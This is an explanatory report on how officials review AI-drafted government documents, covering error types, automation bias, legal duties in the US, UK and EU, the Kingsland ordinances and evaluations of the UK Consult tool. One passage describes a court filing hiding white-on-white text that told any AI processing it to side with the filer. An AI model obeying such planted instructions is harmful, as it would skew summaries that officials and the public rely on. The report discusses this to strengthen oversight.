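# Human review of AI-drafted government documents: interfaces, validation and where oversight should sit

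## What reviewing an AI-drafted government document involves

Government offices write consultation summaries, replies to letters, explanatory notes on bills and reports requested by legislatures. Officials now use AI systems to produce the first version of some of this text. An AI draft is a document, or part of one, that an AI system first wrote. Most rules for this practice require a person to review the draft before it goes out. The reviewer is the person who checks the draft, and the responsible official is the person with the legal or delegated authority to decide the matter or issue the document. In a small office one person may do both jobs, but in a ministry the reviewer often has no authority to approve documents.

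### Which documents governments draft with AI

Governments often start using AI because of the volume of text they have to handle. New Zealand's Treaty Principles Bill drew more submissions than the last two parliaments received combined, according to RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions*, and the Clerk of the House warned that people would soon be unable to handle such numbers in a reasonable time. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reported that British officials used Consult, an in-house tool, in 2025 to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes. The UK's Department for Education also has a tool for drafting letters.

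Explanatory notes are short texts attached to a bill that describe what each clause is meant to achieve. In 2025 New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested whether a language model could write first drafts of these notes. The trial produced a working prototype, but nobody measured whether it saved time.

The Pentagon has made the boldest claims about using AI to draft reports to a legislature. In April 2026 Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary there, said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, to generate a report owed to Congress. The team told him it was their best in five years, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Glassman did not name the report, so outsiders cannot compare it with earlier ones. Two months later the department's chief technology officer,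 Emil Michael, said that AI could draft a congressional report in five hours instead of 200, according to the transcript of the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). When the moderator asked about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model generates in the same confident form as true ones, Michael pointed to an hour-long training course and written policies, and likened the risk to that of a web browser. He did not mention anyone checking the draft. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, concluded that the quality of the work is still an open question. That seems right, because the only evidence for it so far is what the people who run the programme have said.

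### How much published text AI has written

Official inventories of AI use are incomplete. According to Rogelberg, US federal agencies disclosed more than 3,600 active or planned uses of AI for 2025, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt from disclosure. The count therefore need not include the use of AI to draft the Pentagon's reports to Congress.

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, tried to get around this by examining published documents. They collected 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources, including regulators, ministries and military periodicals. They compared documents from 2024, 2025 and early 2026 with a baseline from 2021, before language models were widely used. They ran each document through Pangram, a commercial classifier that splits a text into windows, labels each window as human or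 AI writing, and returns the fraction labelled as AI.

In 2021 that fraction was close to zero everywhere. By 2026 the average was 0.07 for the Chinese sources and 0.05 for the American ones, with 95% intervals of 0.02 to 0.12 and 0.01 to 0.11. Four of the ten sources had a 2026 average whose interval excluded zero:

| Source | Average AI fraction, 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily* (Chinese military newspaper, commentary) | 0.14 | 0.09–0.21 |
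| Cyberspace Administration of China | 0.13 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology | 0.11 | 0.02–0.21 |
| *Military Review* (US Army journal) | 0.10 | 0.04–0.17 |

These values are fractions of text, averaged over documents. A value of 0.10 could mean that one document in ten is wholly AI-written or that a tenth of every document is. Some of the sources are also not typical government documents. *Military Review* publishes essays that officers and researchers sign in their own names, while the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules and notices, had a value of 0.01 with an interval that includes zero. Some samples are very small, such as the five documents from the White House science office for 2026.

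The clean 2021 baseline suggests that the detector, Pangram, seldom mistakes older official prose for AI text, and Atkinson and O'Bryan cite independent evaluations that rank it first among commercial detectors. The baseline does not measure how much AI text Pangram misses. They acknowledge that paraphrase, deliberate evasion and unfamiliar genres can defeat such tools, that independent evidence on Pangram's accuracy in Chinese is limited, and that the method cannot separate drafting from editing or summarising. Pangram also partly funded the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan advise against confident claims about any single document, and an auditor should follow that advice. A high score is a reason to ask the office how it wrote the text, but it does not show whether the text is correct.

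### How a system produces a draft

The process starts when an official types a request. The software usually adds standing instructions about length, tone or template, which the reviewer may never see. In systems with retrieval, a search program then looks through a collection such as statutes, submissions or earlier reports and copies the best-matching passages into the model's input. If the search misses a relevant submission, the model writes without it.

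The model then generates the text one short fragment at a time, calculating each as a likely continuation of everything before it. This step does not compare the finished sentence with the source, so a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one.

The New Zealand prototype shows how much the setup around the model matters. According to a case study written with AI assistance by Apolitical, a network for public servants, ordinary software code parsed the amendment bill and the Act it would change, both of which the state already stores in machine-readable form. The model only wrote the summaries. Its drafts were weak when the team fed in whole bills and improved when the team fed in small sections. Catalyst's *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*, the technology partner's own account, also credits the improvement to handling each clause separately. Larger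 models generally drafted better, but their mistakes were harder to catch, so a reviewer who reads quickly may miss them.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search or code. The model issues a command, perhaps to open a file or run a calculation, and uses the result in the next step, sometimes repeating this loop dozens of times before producing a draft. A figure misread in the second step can therefore end up in a chart, a paragraph and a conclusion. Without the trace, which is the record of the steps, sources and stated reasons, a reviewer sees only the final output. Agents are already common in some offices. Glassman told the April conference that staff had built 100,000 of them on GenAI.mil in two weeks.

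*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) treats agents as a separate class from general-purpose models and from older systems that follow hand-written rules or compute a prediction. It distinguishes two kinds of system only where the difference affects a public value such as accountability. In its review of widely cited research, 41% of papers drew conclusions broader than the system they had studied could support. An official who reads that "AI" did well or badly in government should first find out which kind of system was studied.

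### Five kinds of error

The examples below come from an imaginary AI-drafted summary of a consultation on closing a town's swimming pool, to which 1,200 people replied.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| A source that does not exist | The summary cites a 2023 report, *Leisure in Small Towns*, that nobody ever published. |
| A real source misreported | A health survey found no change in how often residents swim; the summary has it finding a fall. |
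| A wrong number | 640 people opposed the closure, which is 53%; the summary gives 64%. |
| An omission | Ninety wheelchair users wrote that no other pool has a hoist; the summary leaves them out. |
| An unsupported inference or value choice | The summary concludes that the savings justify the closure, which no reply or figure in the file can settle. |

Invented citations get most of the attention, partly because they have turned up in published reports, but they are among the easier errors to catch. A reviewer who looks for the source won't find it. A misreported source takes longer to catch because the reviewer has to open it and read the passage. An omission is harder still to catch. Every sentence in the pool summary could be true and the wheelchair users could still be missing, which the reviewer would discover only by reading the replies.

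Human drafting is not a safe alternative, because people also make errors in legal text. AI sometimes finds these errors. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that flagged a flaw in gambling legislation, and Stokel-Walker puts the resulting tax loss at about €2 million a month.

### Verification, validation, judgement and approval

"Review" commonly refers to four activities at once, and an office that does one of them can easily believe it has done them all.

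Verification is the narrow task of checking a particular statement against its source or by recalculation, and it has a right answer. In the pool case, someone counts the objections, gets 640, divides by 1,200 and corrects the percentage.

Validation means judging whether the document as a whole is accurate, complete and fit for its purpose. The reviewer needs to know the subject and the source material. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies the UK Parliament, was asking for validation when she told Stokel-Walker that people must still check whether the themes and sentiment from such a tool are accurate. A reviewer could verify every figure in the pool summary and still have to reject it because of the ninety missing replies.

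Judgement covers questions the evidence cannot answer, such as how much weight to give those ninety people against the savings. The order of paragraphs in an AI draft, or a word like "only", can imply an answer without anyone noticing. The reviewer then has to spot this and take the question to someone entitled to decide it.

The responsible official issues the document by approving it, and becomes answerable for it. Approval gives the document authority but does not make it more accurate. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that such systems need someone who can be held accountable for "who did what, when". A signature meets that need only if the file also records who verified which statements and who made the choices.

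The gap can have legal consequences. The US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to draft supporting text for new rules. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a judge can strike down a rule if the agency skipped required procedures.

### The three controls inside "human review"

Organisations often list "human review" in a risk register as the safeguard against AI error. In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, Hopkins argues that the phrase obscures at least three separate controls. Hopkins, who has worked in British policing, investigations and risk for 17 years, bases his argument on court cases.

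One control is making sure the reviewer can see the information that matters. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself hid tiny white text on a white background in his filings. Most of it instructed any AI system processing them to agree with him. The trick failed because the Connecticut court was not using AI to decide the filing, but the file still contained text that a machine could read and a person would not see. Anyone could hide the same kind of text in a consultation response, and an official reading the page would not know why the AI summary leaned the way it did.

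Review also depends on the reviewer having a real means of verifying the document. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, AI-generated transcripts carried an actual court transcriber's name, registration number and signature, though she had neither transcribed nor certified them. Opposing counsel uncovered the fraud by obtaining an independent transcript, finding 39 discrepancies and contacting her. A closer reading of the AI-generated transcripts alone would not have exposed it, because they had everything that normally signals authority.

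The last is that approval stays attached to the version the organisation uses. In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found and removed the invented authorities in an AI draft and prepared a clean copy. The uncorrected draft reached the court anyway. If his account is true, the review caught the errors but did not keep them out of the version the court received.

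Three court disputes cannot show how often each failure occurs, and *Elliott* is a near miss. They do show that one control can work while another fails, since the lawyer in *JMOR* saw the errors and checked them but still lost track of the version. Hopkins therefore wants evidence that reviewers catch realistic errors under their normal working conditions, approval tied to a specific version so that later changes are visible, and a warning when machine-readable material could influence the system unseen. He also wants the time spent on review counted, because if a tool saves ten minutes of drafting and an experienced colleague then spends fifteen on checks, the work has moved to that colleague.

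His three controls protect a document's accuracy and integrity, but they don't establish who may decide what it recommends. A reviewer could see everything, verify every statement and release the right version of the pool summary, even though nobody with authority had decided to call the closure justified.

### When the reviewer stops checking

All of these controls assume that the reviewer is checking, but people who work with automated systems often check less than they think. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that usually seems to work, as when a reviewer who has found no errors in twenty summaries stops opening the replies behind the next one. Automation bias is following a system's output over other evidence, including evidence that it is wrong, as when a reviewer counts 640 objections but leaves the 64% unchanged because the software produced it. Overreliance is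 accepting wrong AI output for any reason, so it also covers a reviewer who checked diligently but did not know enough about swimming pools to ask about the hoist.

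## Deciding which judgements officials must make themselves

Closer checking would not prevent all of these failures, because an AI draft can also settle questions of judgement, such as whether the savings from closing the pool outweigh the loss of its hoist. An official who only approves the draft may never notice that there was a judgement to make.

### Six kinds of work behind a document

Most government documents involve six tasks: finding material, summarising it, recommending a course of action, weighing the interests of the people affected, deciding, and giving reasons. Offices usually divide these tasks among several people. An AI system can produce text for all six in one run, which makes it hard to see where one task ends and the next begins.

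| Work | What an official loses by only approving the AI's version | What the official should do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding material | Any sign of what the search missed | Choose the collection and list what a complete search must contain |
| Summarising | Detail, and the unexpected point that only one reply raises | Read a sample of the originals, including some that the summary leaves out |
| Recommending | The options that the draft does not mention | List the options before opening the draft |
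| Weighing interests | The choice of whose loss counts for more | Set the weights and write them down |
| Deciding | A real chance to reach a different answer | Choose, knowing the main facts and the case against |
| Giving reasons | The discovery that an argument falls apart on paper | State the actual grounds, then use AI for the wording if it helps |

AI can do much of the finding and summarising, and can suggest recommendations, if someone checks the results. Officials should still do the weighing, make the decision and settle the reasons for it. This division is difficult to maintain because a summary often already contains some weighing.

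### How a ranked list weighs the objections

Suppose the AI draft on the imaginary pool now includes the wheelchair users and lists four objections "in order of importance". The system has sorted them by how many people raised each one. An official who sorted them by how much each person stands to lose might put them in a very different order.

| Objection | People who raised it | Place by number of people | Place by loss to each person |
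|---|---|---|---|
| Longer journey to another pool | 310 | 1 | 3 |
| The café would close | 140 | 2 | 4 |
| No other pool has a hoist | 90 | 3 | 1 |
| School swimming lessons would end | 60 | 4 | 2 |

Every count is correct, so the draft passes verification. But councillors who read the top two objections could pay for a bus, keep a kiosk open and believe they had answered the public's main concerns, while ninety people lost the only pool they can use.

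The grouping matters as much as the order. If the system files the hoist under "accessibility" together with complaints about parking, the total for that category goes up but the hoist is no longer visible as a separate issue. If 100 people send the same campaign letter, someone has to decide whether to count it as one argument or 100.

The official can avoid this by choosing the sorting rule before the system runs, or by asking for an unranked list and ranking it personally. The unranked list could be alphabetical, since readers are unlikely to mistake that order for a judgement. The order could also matter legally in England, where the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to equality for disabled people, because sorting by headcount will tend to place a small minority lower on the list.

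### United States: considering the case and giving reasons

Long before AI, American courts considered whether officials could make decisions without reviewing the evidence themselves. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for them. They alleged that he had issued the order without hearing or reading the evidence or their arguments. The statute entitled them to a full hearing, and the Supreme Court held that this required the person deciding to consider the evidence and arguments. Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." Subordinates could take, sift and analyse the evidence, as long as the Secretary considered it before deciding.

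The Court soon made this duty hard to enforce. When the case returned in 1938, the Court accepted that the Secretary had considered the evidence sufficiently by reading the firms' briefs and talking to staff who had analysed the testimony, although it struck down his order on other grounds. In 1941 it said that lawyers should never have questioned him about how he reached his decision. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) still allowed such questioning where there was a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

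*Morgan* also concerned a statute that required a hearing, so it does not govern every letter or report. Where it applies, an official who signs an AI draft unread breaks the duty, but the people affected will seldom be able to prove it. Chat logs might provide proof, because they record what the official asked for and how quickly the official accepted the draft. It is unclear whether courts will let lawyers use the logs this way.

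The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts examine an agency's written reasoning. A federal agency that makes a rule must normally publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and explain the rule's basis and purpose. Courts must set aside a rule that is arbitrary or capricious. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a rule fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have also judged agencies on the reasons they gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot later replace a bad AI-drafted rationale with a better one.

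The US Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with Gemini may test these standards. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026), citing ProPublica, reports that officials there expect AI to do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. The department's general counsel said that a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes to produce and that the department wanted rules that were "good enough". Staff feared that their job would shrink to proofreading.

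Ascher, a lawyer who opposes the plan, argues that to meet its duties an agency must independently confirm that a model's reasoning is complete and reliable, not just proofread its output. This could take as much human judgement as an ordinary rule. He calls these arguments reasonable but untested. They look strongest where a draft ignores a serious comment or misstates the evidence, because a judge can see that in the published rule. He also suggests that opponents could challenge a rule because officials rubber-stamped it, whatever it contains. That seems much harder, since the later *Morgan* decisions stop opponents from asking officials what they were thinking.

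### United Kingdom: delegation and fettered discretion

Under UK law, when Parliament gives a power to a minister, only the minister or the department's own officials may exercise it, unless legislation lets them delegate it to someone else. Courts have accepted since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) that officials can act in the minister's name, because no minister could take every decision personally. Councils may pass decisions to a committee or an officer under the Local Government Act 1972, but a software supplier does not count as either.

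The person who holds the power must also keep an open mind, and lawyers call a failure to do so "fettering" a discretion. Under *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), an official may follow a policy but may not refuse to listen to someone with something new to say.

Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, apply these rules to officials who trust software too much. An official who unthinkingly follows an in-house algorithm may fetter the discretion, while one who unthinkingly follows a supplier's product may in effect hand the discretion to the supplier. They say that such reliance "probably" breaches the law, a sensible caution because they had little case law to go on. They looked at policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare in six other countries and found that unfairness caused by automation bias had not become a major legal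 concern in any of them. They also examined 35 systematic reviews of AI in government, few of which paid the bias much attention.

In their checklist, they recommend barring people from interfering with a machine's output where the machine clearly performs better. That makes sense for counting replies, but applying it to weighing objections would produce the fettered discretion they warn about. Because they assign judgement and empathy to people, an office has to separate calculation from judgement before using the checklist.

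Under UK law, a minister may decide on the basis of a summary, but the Court of Appeal held in *R (National Association of Health Stores) v Department of Health* (2005) that a minister does not automatically know what officials know. If an AI summary leaves out a fact that the law requires the minister to consider, the decision may be unlawful even though the fact was in the department's files.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

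Article 14 of the EU AI Act is probably the best-known legal rule on human oversight of AI, but much document drafting falls outside it because it covers only "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component or product under listed product-safety laws, or if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

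Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, but it does not list consultation summaries, ministerial letters or explanatory notes. Even in the listed areas, Article 6 exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. An office therefore has to look at what the system is used for, because the high-risk rules could apply to a language model when it assesses a benefits claim but not when it drafts a press release.

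Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

When it does apply, the companies that develop these systems (providers) will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 14(4)(b) also requires the system to enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

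As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the legislative history does not explain why it names only one. Their main criticism is that the Act puts the duty of awareness on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer instead or as well. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and accountability, which also affect how far people over-rely on a system. For example, a benefits officer with a long queue of claims may over-rely on the system even if the provider has added a warning to the screen.

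They expect some providers to treat posting a notice as enough to meet the duty. They want technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold deployers responsible as well as providers. They also doubt that regulators could easily enforce the duty, because proving that someone was biased towards a machine's answer often requires knowing the right answer. Where officials weigh interests, there may be no right answer to compare with, so an auditor will learn more by asking who made the choice and on what grounds.

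### Kingsland's ordinances

Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia (population about 20,000), often does work that would otherwise go to an in-house lawyer. He gave a reporter his ChatGPT history, which contained 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) reports that Spell told the chatbot to rewrite data centre rules proposed for DeKalb County, also in Georgia, for Kingsland, and had a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later, the council passed the ordinance 3–0, after one member praised whoever had put it together.

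Some of the choices in Kingsland's draft data center ordinance had been made for a different place, and others had no clear author. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* reports that the noise limits and the rule on cooling systems came from DeKalb. The draft also allowed large projects in a "Heavy Industrial" zoning district that Kingsland's code reportedly does not have. It let the city manager approve alternatives to the required cooling system, a power that the city usually gives to its planning commission or council. Anyone who compared the draft with the city's code could have caught the missing district. Who should approve cooling alternatives is a political question, and the council could answer it only if somebody noticed the clause.

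A water ordinance from October 2025 went through even faster. Spell asked ChatGPT for it in one sentence. ChatGPT offered a fuller version, then a resolution setting fees, then a guide to carrying it out, and he answered "yes" each time. The conversation took three minutes, according to El País' *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*, a Uruguayan newspaper's commentary on the case. The council approved the package almost word for word two weeks later. The city's water superintendent had read the ordinance beforehand, but when the reporter asked about the fees, he did not recognise the $50 inspection charge and said a $25 annual charge was a mistake because people were supposed to pay it once.

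Spell told Transformer that every ordinance gets human review. That may well be true, since the superintendent did read the water ordinance, but a claim of human review guarantees little. When the reporter asked for the reason behind a decision in a resolution suspending apartment construction, Spell told him to ask GPT.

*Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (News4JAX, 2026) reports that the city later said in a public notice that the data centre ordinance needed more work, including on how it fitted the zoning rules. According to Tom's Hardware, the council repealed it in May 2026 after an environmental group objected that there had been no public hearing. Spell disputes that the law required one. A city could miss a hearing with any draft, so the lack of one here is little evidence about AI.

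Nobody knows how typical Kingsland is, because when the reporter sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments, most of those that replied refused or sent a few screenshots. Kingsland had no policy on AI, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of the investigation.

### The differing rules of Irish departments

Irish departments do have rules, but the rules differ widely. The Irish Times collected ministers' answers to a series of parliamentary questions in 2026.

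| Department | Rule |
|---|---|
| Foreign Affairs | Staff may not use AI to generate policy documents, speeches, parliamentary answers or press releases |
| Transport | No AI for parliamentary answers or replies to the public, but AI may write first drafts of some official documents |
| Public Expenditure | AI may help with background research but may not generate memos for Government, parliamentary answers or speeches |
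| Health | No generative AI for official work without an approved business case and a risk assessment |
| Children | No AI drafting without human oversight, and staff must disclose AI-generated content |
| Enterprise | AI may write initial drafts and support decisions, but staff must make their own value judgements |

Most of these rules depend on the type of document or the procedure, which makes them easy to follow and audit but leaves a gap. An official in Public Expenditure could ask an AI system which evidence matters, write every sentence of the memo by hand and comply fully, yet the minister would see only what the system had selected.

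The Enterprise rule comes closest to protecting the judgement itself, although it relies on staff to recognise value judgements. Defence's rules similarly forbid AI from replacing human judgement in developing policy. All of these are ministers' descriptions of their own departments, so they do not show what staff actually do.

### Evidence from child welfare and unemployment benefits

Two studies from 2026 tested AI on casework, which differs from drafting reports or laws but raises the same question of what to leave to the official. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency worried that it was staying involved with some families longer than necessary, and wanted to know whether software could track families' progress from caseworkers' notes.

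The researchers first used BERTopic, a program that groups passages by subject, to compare the goals in families' service plans with the notes. They then used a language model, Llama 3.1, to pick out the notes relevant to those goals, and labelled the same notes by hand to check its output. Finally, they used the model to see which themes appeared in the relevant and irrelevant notes.

The tools could signal progress or a departure from the plan, but they failed on developments that took a social worker's training and discretion to recognise, which were the ones practitioners most wanted help with. For example, one goal in the files was for a child to grow up with parents who resolve conflict healthily. Software might find the note that says a father attended a course, but someone who knows the family has to judge whether the parents now handle conflict well. The study used past notes, so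 it cannot show whether caseworkers would decide better or worse with such a tool.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with Colorado's unemployment insurance office. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends them questions before deciding the claim. The AI system suggested topics, the adjudicator chose among them or added instructions, and the system drafted questions for the adjudicator to edit. The system did not decide claims.

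Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims, alternating between weeks with and without the tool, and produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with AI against adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear difference |
| Adjudicator with AI against AI alone | 202 | Reviewers preferred the adjudicator with AI |
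| AI alone against the questions originally sent | 90 | 54% preferred AI, 31% the original |
| Adjudicator alone in the trial against the questions originally sent | 105 | 56% preferred the trial version, 26% the original |

The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. All eight adjudicators called it useful, and half believed that it saved time. An office that had only surveyed its staff, or only compared the AI with its old files, would have judged the tool a success. But adjudicators working without AI improved on the old files by at least as much, perhaps because they were experienced, unhurried and aware that someone was watching. The AI's improvement over the old files was also statistically weak (p = 0.1).

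The adjudicators did seem to exercise judgement. They sent the AI's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and their edits improved it. Magesh and colleagues take this as a sign that automation bias was not a serious problem. That goes a little far, because the trial did not plant errors to see whether adjudicators would catch them, and it is unclear whether they read the drafts they left unchanged. Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and they wrote clearly better questions with it. This suggests that the tool may help weaker drafters most, but a larger trial is needed because the group had only two people. The system also ran on a small model, so a current one might do better.

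### The objection that officials have always signed other people's text

When a colleague claimed that AI had written resolutions by Marvin Arrington Jr., a commissioner in Fulton County, Georgia, Arrington neither confirmed nor denied it. He said that officials already use staff, attorneys, templates and search engines, and that technology "does not cast a vote", according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?*.

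A good deal of law supports him. *Morgan* let subordinates sift the evidence, and *Carltona* lets officials take decisions in a minister's name. Spell could have copied DeKalb's rules by hand and made some of the same mistakes. The Colorado trial gives no reason to think that people under pressure write better text. Requiring officials to write their own documents would outlaw most ordinary administration without making anyone think more carefully about the pool.

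But a junior official does more than supply words. She may know that the city has no Heavy Industrial district, she can object, and she can explain why she proposed a $50 fee. A chatbot will also produce an explanation when asked, but that doesn't mean anybody chose the fee for that reason. The junior is also part of the department, which is why *Carltona* covers her. A contractor is a closer comparison with AI, and UK law already bars a minister from handing a discretion to an outside firm without legal authority.

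The objection also holds only if the old way of signing was good enough. Signing a junior's paper without thinking about it is the same failure as signing a chatbot's, though AI makes it easier to do often. In both cases, the responsible official should be able to say why the document favours one interest over another and what would have changed the decision. A routine letter that restates settled policy leaves almost nothing to explain, so a factual check is enough before approval. But a person needs to choose a fee, a ranking or a planning restriction. Another Kingsland ordinance kept small homes about 150 metres away from existing housing developments, and according to El País, Spell could not remember whether he or ChatGPT had picked the distance.

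## Choosing the points at which people review

The stage at which people check an AI draft affects which errors they can find. When Lee Spell asked ChatGPT for the ordinance on small homes, the council saw only the finished text, which did not show whether a number came from an official or from the system. If Spell had written down the distance he wanted before asking for the draft, he would have known afterwards whether the distance in the text was his or ChatGPT's.

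A review point is a stage at which work stops until a person has checked it. An office can put one before drafting starts, at an intermediate product such as a list of sources or themes, or at the finished draft. It can also check a sample of documents after release, without stopping work, and it can decide whether to permit the AI drafting tool.

### What each place can catch

| Place | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses | Cost of finding those errors later |
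|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or outline | The wrong question, a missing option, a sorting rule that favours large groups | Everything the system gets wrong afterwards | The office has to redo all the work built on the instruction |
| Intermediate product | A missed source, two issues merged into one, a wrong total | Mistakes that the system makes when it writes the prose | The office has to rerun the later steps and check them again |
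| Finished draft | Invented or misreported sources, wrong numbers, unsupported conclusions | Most omissions, unless the reviewer opens the originals | A public correction, or a decision based on a false statement |
| Sample after release | Faults that recur across many documents | Rare faults, and most faults in documents outside the sample | More people act on the faulty documents, and the office has to trace them all |
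| Permission to use the tool | A tool that does the task badly, or reviewers with no time or means to check it | A mistake in a particular document, and anything that changes after approval | The office may have to reopen every document the tool helped to write |

Mistakes become harder to correct the later someone catches them, as with the pool objections that the system sorted by headcount. A colleague who reads the instruction before the system runs can change the sorting rule in a minute. If the colleague sees only the finished summary, someone has to reorder the objections and rewrite the conclusions that depended on the order. After the council has voted, it must either reopen the decision or defend a vote based on a misleading summary.

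Most rules have people check the finished draft, which is a good way to catch invented reports and wrong percentages but not omissions such as the missing wheelchair users.

Reviewing a sample after release is useful when an office sends many similar documents. If 2% of letters give the wrong telephone number, a reviewer who carefully reads 100 letters chosen at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one letter in a thousand has the error, the chance is below 10%.

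### How Consult works

Consult, the UK tool for sorting consultation responses, involves people at several of these places. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a government team, built it for the roughly 600 public consultations that the government runs each year. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), written for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes the process:

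1. **Theme generation.** Software groups similar answers to each question and proposes themes, using all the available responses.
2. **Sign-off.** Officials who know the policy add, edit or remove themes.
3. **Mapping.** A language model assigns one or more of the approved themes to each answer.
4. **Checking.** A reviewer sees one answer next to its themes, corrects the tick boxes where necessary and saves the result.

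A dashboard then shows how often each theme appeared, and officials use it to write up the findings. In the evaluations, reviewers checked the mapping to measure how well Consult worked. An office that uses the tool still has to decide how much of the mapping to check.

Sign-off matters most because a mistake in the list of themes affects every later step. Suppose the list for the pool includes the hoist under "accessibility" rather than as its own theme. Even if the model files all ninety replies correctly, the reviewers at step 4 might each see a few of them and miss the pattern.

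### Signing off themes in Scotland

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tried the process on a live Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew more than 2,000 responses. Four policy officials worked on the themes, then six reviewers divided the responses among themselves and checked every one.

The officials liked the first list of themes but found sign-off demanding. Consult first showed them three example responses for each theme, which was too few to judge by, so the team raised the number to ten. Each change created new documents to keep track of, and the task did not get easier with practice. The officials also feared making mistakes because they could not edit the themes after approving them. In at least one case they made a change that a headcount would not have suggested, splitting a theme covering "all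 protected characteristics" into a separate theme for each, such as disability or age. A council could separate the hoist from complaints about parking in the same way.

The approved list still had gaps. Reviewers added the label "Other" to 14% of responses, using it 793 times, compared with 47 for Consult. Some of these labels were mistakes or marked negative replies, but others marked themes missing from the list. The officials later found that Consult's original long list had contained most of these themes, and concluded that they should have trusted the AI's themes more. Makinson and colleagues also propose mapping a small sample of responses before sign-off, so that officials can see what the shorter list leaves out.

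Reviewers left Consult's mapping unchanged for 60% of responses and took a median of 23 seconds over each response. Makinson and colleagues say that the corrections had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, but in their own example the corrections reversed the top two themes on one question. Consult had put theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277. After the corrections, B was first with 329 and A second with 250. On two other questions a theme moved five places. Such changes could mislead a minister who reads only the top line, though perhaps not one who reads the whole list.

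The reviewers hoped to stop checking every response in future, but they did not want to rely on the output without any human checks.

### What people checked for the Water Commission

The best-known figures for Consult come from the Independent Water Commission's review of the water sector in England and Wales. According to the UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts took 22 hours to check the results.

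Twenty-two hours works out to about 1.6 seconds per response. Nobody can read a response and judge its themes that quickly, so the experts must have checked something smaller.

The Independent Water Commission (2025) says the evaluation compared Consult with human reviewers on a sample of responses. At the median speeds in the DWP and Scottish evaluations, 19 and 23 seconds per check, reviewers could complete roughly 3,400 to 4,200 checks in 22 hours. The real number was probably lower, because some answers take much longer than the median. If the 22 hours included two people checking each answer, they covered about half as many different answers. This is only an estimate, because the press release does not say what the hours included.

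The responses also varied a great deal:

| Route | Responses |
|---|---|
| Joint campaign by 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage | 28,458 |
| Organise campaign | 15,741 |
| Separate Surfers Against Sewage campaign | 3,176 |
| WildFish campaign | 970 |
| Online platform, email and post | 1,769 |

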